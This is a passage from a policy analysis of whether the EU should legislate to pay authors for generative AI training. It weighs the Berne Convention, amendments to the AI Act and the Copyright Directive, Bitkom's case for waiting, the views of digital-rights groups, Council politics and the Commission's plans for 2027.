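The Convention also forbids making the enjoyment of an author's rights depend on formalities. A collecting society can ask an author for her bank details before it pays her, but a rule that she has no claim until she registers her works would be easier to challenge under the Convention, at least if the payment counts as part of copyright.

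What foreign authors receive could be the question with the most money at stake. Countries in the Berne Convention generally have to give foreign authors the same rights as their own, including rights introduced later. American novelists could therefore claim a share of the payments under a European remuneration right, and English-language books are likely to make up a large part of the training material. Supporters can reply that this is fair, since companies use those books too. But a minister who wants to support European culture may be disappointed by how much of the money leaves Europe.

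Lawmakers could try to avoid this by creating a levy outside copyright law and spending it on grants for European artists. They could argue that Berne does not cover a charge on output that copies no work. Anna would then have to apply for a grant instead of claiming a share, and the levy would look more like a tax. EU tax measures normally need the consent of all twenty-seven governments, so fifteen supporters would not be enough.

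## Is a new law needed, or would better use of the existing rules do?

Compulsory payment for authors needs new legislation, because neither the AI Act nor the Copyright Directive requires companies to pay for training that the law permits. The Commission could make some improvements to transparency and enforcement with its existing powers, but the quickest legal routes can also achieve the least.

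### Four legal routes

The Commission could begin by lowering the thresholds in the training-data template, so that providers would have to name more of the datasets and websites they used. It can't demand a list of works, because the AI Act requires only a summary. It could also seek a stricter Code of Practice, but companies sign the Code voluntarily. xAI has already declined to sign the copyright chapter, and others might leave if the commitments became expensive.

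Guidance on valid opt-outs would also be quick, but earlier guidance on Article 17 of the Copyright Directive shows the limits of this approach. Article 17 makes large platforms responsible for infringing uploads. In June 2021 the Commission advised that filters should automatically block only "manifestly infringing" content. The European Pirate Party's *Review of the Copyright in the Digital Single Market Directive* (2026) points out that this advice did not bind the platforms or correct national laws that departed from it.

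An amendment of the AI Act could go further. Lawmakers could make copyright policies public, give authors a formal right to complain to the AI Office, and add a service that lets authors search the training data for their works. The Act would be an awkward place for payment rules, though, because it has no rules on who owns a claim or who collects the money.

Those questions belong in copyright law. Lawmakers could amend the Copyright Directive to settle whether the text and data mining exception covers generative AI, and to add a remuneration right or a presumption of use. They could instead put the same rules in a separate regulation, as Parliament's drafters proposed.

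The European Pirate Party prefers regulations because states transposed Article 17 so differently. Germany and Austria protect lawful uploads from being blocked in advance, while Spain and Italy keep disputed uploads offline until the dispute ends. States could differ in the same way over a presumption of use. But even a regulation would rely partly on national law, since collecting societies and civil courts work under national rules.

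| Route | Payment | Transparency | Enforcement | Lawful access | Possible start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New template, Code or guidance | No | More websites and datasets named | Easier checks by the AI Office | Clearer opt-out signals | 2027 |
| AI Act amendment | Unlikely | A search service for works | A right to complain, duties to keep records | Little change | From 2028 |
| Copyright Directive amendment | Yes | A right to information | A presumption of use, better remedies | A clearer, wider or narrower exception | 2030 to 2032 |
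| Separate regulation | Yes | A right to information | The same, in one wording for the whole EU | The same | From 2028 |

The dates for the three legislative routes assume that the Commission presents a bill in May 2027. At the recent average of 13 months, Parliament and the Council would agree in June 2028. At the pace of the Copyright Directive, they would agree in December 2029, after the next European elections, so a newly elected Parliament would have to finish the work. Transposing a directive would add about two years. A regulation can also include a waiting period; for example, providers of general-purpose models had a year to prepare for their duties under the AI Act.

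An AI Act amendment could be faster. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and it became law the following year. But lawmakers were hurrying to postpone the duties for high-risk systems before they took effect. A copyright amendment would have no such deadline.

### The case for waiting

The best-developed argument against new law comes from Bitkom, a German industry association with more than 2,200 member companies. Its *Update on AI & Copyright*, published in July 2026, argues that nobody can yet fully assess the AI Act's duties because they took effect only in August 2025. The AI Office had held its enforcement powers for only 110 days when the ministers made their call.

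On transparency, this is a good argument. The largest developers left the list of websites out of their summaries. If the AI Office makes them add it, lawmakers can find out how much a complete summary helps newspapers and photo agencies before they design something stricter. Bitkom has little reason to object, since it calls the summary essential and lists the main websites among the summary's required contents. But it would probably oppose a stricter template, because it also asks policymakers to keep the Act's transparency requirements within what was agreed in the Code.

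There is also a case for waiting for the courts. If the Court of Justice eventually rules that the exception does not cover generative AI, companies will need licences for training in the EU. A payment designed for training without permission would then rest on the false assumption that such training is legal. But the Court may avoid the question in its pending case. Negotiations on a bill would also last at least a year, so lawmakers could still adapt the text to a ruling.

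Waiting for better compliance with the AI Act makes little sense on the question of payment, because compliance would not show whether authors need a right to be paid. Bitkom would leave payment to the market. It says AI companies and European publishers have already agreed multi-year partnerships without being obliged to, and that a statutory scheme would replace their negotiated prices with lower official ones. Large publishers have reason to worry about that, but authors who have never been offered a licence do not, since they have no negotiated price to lose.

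The association also points out that EU law already gives rights holders injunctions, damages and tools to preserve evidence. But an author can use most of them only once she can show that a company copied her work.

Several governments think the existing rules themselves are inadequate. Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration for AI* summarises the culture ministers' debate of 12 May 2026. Latvia said the current framework did not address generative models, and Croatia wanted a "fast and targeted" revision. Spain's minister, Ernest Urtasun, named three issues: the scope of Article 4, the conditions for training on protected works, and the transparency of AI models. The AI Office can act on transparency but has no power to settle the other two.

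### Would a new law drive AI companies away?

Bitkom treats copyright as a question of competitiveness and supports this with several comparisons:

- In 2024, the United States produced 40 frontier AI models and the EU three.
- European companies receive 6% of global AI funding, American companies 61%.
- In mid-2025, about 75% of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips was in the United States and 5% in Europe.

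The figures show how far behind Europe is, but they don't explain the gap. In 2024 the EU already had the exception that the association wants to keep, while American developers were relying on fair use, whose limits US courts were still deciding. Energy prices and access to capital probably explain more of the gap than copyright does.

The argument about uncertainty is better. According to the association, investors in AI infrastructure plan five to ten years ahead, so a bill debated until 2029 could delay some decisions. But investors face uncertainty without a bill too, as long as courts disagree about what the exception covers. A clear law could end that uncertainty, even if it made training more expensive. The association adds that investors have cited France's proposed presumption of use as a reason to move money elsewhere, but it names none of these investors.

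Its objections to particular designs are more useful to lawmakers. If companies had to license one class of works, they might train on free material instead, and their models could get worse. That is a real risk with a charge on training, but a much smaller one with Germany's proposed payment for output, which a provider couldn't avoid by changing its training data.

Bitkom also doubts that a voluntary register of opt-outs would give developers certainty. Developers would know which works were listed, but they couldn't assume that the rest were free to use. This objection shows only that a register can't be the sole method.

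Some people want the EU's intellectual property office to check on authors' behalf whether a company used their works. The association warns that the office would need source lists, filtering rules and contracts, and that holding them all in one place would make it a very attractive target for hackers. But it concedes that safeguards could address these problems. This concession is important because a trusted office could answer an author's question without publishing the company's data.

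### Objections from digital-rights groups

Digital-rights groups share some of the industry's worries but don't defend the rules as they are. Creative Commons rejects a remuneration right but proposes a levy to pay for a fund that supports open information. It also wants lawmakers to clarify and broaden the research exception, partly to help people who develop AI in the public interest. On transparency, it would begin with the AI Act, by developing good practice for filling in the existing template.

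The European Pirate Party is closer to the authors' position. It argues that the opt-out places an unrealistic burden on individuals and asks the Commission to examine whether some commercial training should need stronger consent. It also wants a compulsory, searchable register of training data. But it fears that collective licensing would strengthen large publishers and collecting societies while weakening the creators they represent, and that costly duties would shut out open-source developers.

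These are mostly arguments about how to write a law, and lawmakers could answer them by letting creators refuse collective arrangements and by reducing small developers' duties. Some authors also share the fear of losing control. In a French survey that a member state cited to the Council in 2024, 65% of visual and literary authors opposed the use of their works for training generative AI, even for payment. Two authors' organisations ran the survey, so its respondents may not be typical, but the result suggests that money alone may not satisfy many authors.

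### How governments changed their minds

Two years before the November call, most governments that answered a Council survey considered a new law unnecessary "at this stage" and wanted to implement, apply and monitor the existing rules first. Several already thought that a new EU law would be appropriate in future. Hungary sent out the questions in late June 2024, a few days before it took over the chair of the Council, and received twenty replies. The Council of the EU's *Policy questionnaire on the relationship between generative Artificial Intelligence and copyright* (2024) summarises them without naming the states.

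The same governments were dissatisfied with how the rules worked. Many said that rights holders could not check whether companies respected their opt-outs. According to the summary's main findings, most also thought that AI training went beyond the text and data mining exception. This may help explain why they were willing to wait, since on that view companies already needed permission. But an Advocate General took the opposite view in an opinion published shortly before the November call, which makes the governments' view harder to rely on.

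States had already raised some ideas from the later debate. A few proposed a presumption of use, although all states agreed that a special liability regime was unnecessary for the time being. They disagreed about a payment scheme. One government suggested that if there had to be one, it might make sense to link it to AI output, as Germany now proposes.

By late 2025, most of the states that answered a further round of questions wanted immediate action, so opinion does seem to have shifted. But comparing the 2024 questionnaire with the November 2026 call somewhat exaggerates the shift, because the questionnaire went to the Council's working party on copyright, while the call came from culture ministers, who have more reason to side with authors.

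### Culture ministers, economy ministers and the other twelve states

The Council is legally one body, although different ministers attend depending on the subject. Culture ministers could make the November call on their own, but a copyright bill would normally go through the working party on copyright and the ministers responsible for the single market and industry.

Culture ministries deal mainly with authors, publishers and film producers. Economy ministries also deal with companies that develop AI or want to buy it cheaply, so Bertuzzi expected the two to clash. A third ministry may be responsible for copyright, as the justice ministry is in Germany. Germany's reply to the Commission combines a proposed payment with a warning about more expensive AI models, and looks like a compromise between ministries.

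Fifteen states are just enough to meet the Council's requirement on the number of countries. If one of their economy ministries persuaded its government to oppose the text, the group would need the support of one of the twelve states that did not join.

Little is known about the twelve member states that did not join the call. They can't all be identified, because news reports name only six of the fifteen supporters. Staying out does not necessarily mean that a government opposes the call. Four governments joined only after Euronews reported on it on 17 November, and others may have run out of time, disliked the wording, or preferred to wait for the Commission's proposal.

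The May debate is another reason not to read too much into a missing signature. Agence Europe reports that the member states that spoke supported the Spanish approach. Croatia was one of them, and it asked for a fast revision. It has not been reported whether Croatia joined the November call, but if it didn't, that request would be much better evidence of its position than the missing signature.

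### What the Commission is planning

The Commission has not ruled out a new law, but it has not promised the one the ministers want. At the May debate, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission was looking closely at the data mining exception and the rules on remuneration. She was "willing to consider new measures" for creators. The Commission also asks for views on possible future measures in *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis*, a notice about technology and copyright.

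The call for evidence that followed the debate covers much more than AI. The European Pirate Party's reply also deals with piracy of live events and royalties for performers from outside the EU. On AI, the reply says the Commission is exploring collective licences, mediation and arbitration. These would make it easier to reach agreements, but would not necessarily give authors a statutory right to payment. A broad package also gives governments more to bargain over, which could delay the part on AI.

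A more targeted consultation followed, and Creative Commons set out its main points for the consultation in October. Cornelißen reports that by 28 November the Commission had closed its consultation but not presented a draft, and that the work programme schedules a legislative package touching on copyright for the second quarter of 2027.

That date is uncertain. In the technology passage of its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), the European Commission promises to "support creators" and propose a broader "digital transformation package", but the passage does not mention a copyright bill or specify a quarter. The Commission usually puts the dates of individual proposals in an annex, so Cornelißen may well be right. Even if the date is right, a package that touches on copyright need not contain any of the payment designs.

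The Commission adopted the programme on 4 November, sixteen days before the ministers' call, so it can't be a response to them. The programme strongly emphasises simpler rules and lower administrative costs. New payment and record-keeping duties would be hard to reconcile with those aims, so a narrow bill on opt-outs and licensing could be more likely than the German model.

The Commission's AI strategy for the cultural and creative sectors should come before any bill. Agence Europe and the German culture minister of state's planning paper, *Eckpunktepapier FORTSCHRITTSAGENDA KULTUR + KI*, both give its date as the first quarter of 2027. A strategy creates no legal duties, but it could show which demands the Commission intends to take up.

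Parliament's culture committee adopted its recommendations for the strategy on 1 December 2026, with 21 votes in favour and three abstentions (Schlinger, 2026, *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten*). The committee wants a transparent licensing market and asks the Commission to assess how AI affects creators' bargaining power. It also wants publicly funded AI projects to comply fully with copyright and transparency rules.

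Hélder Sousa Silva, the Portuguese member in charge of the text, said the aim was to enforce existing rules, identify clear gaps and, where appropriate, call for targeted legislation. That sounds more cautious than Parliament's position in March, when it had already concluded in a resolution that current copyright law was not enough. But he also insisted that creators must be able to refuse the use of their works for AI training, so he would probably not support a law that paid them but abolished the opt-out.
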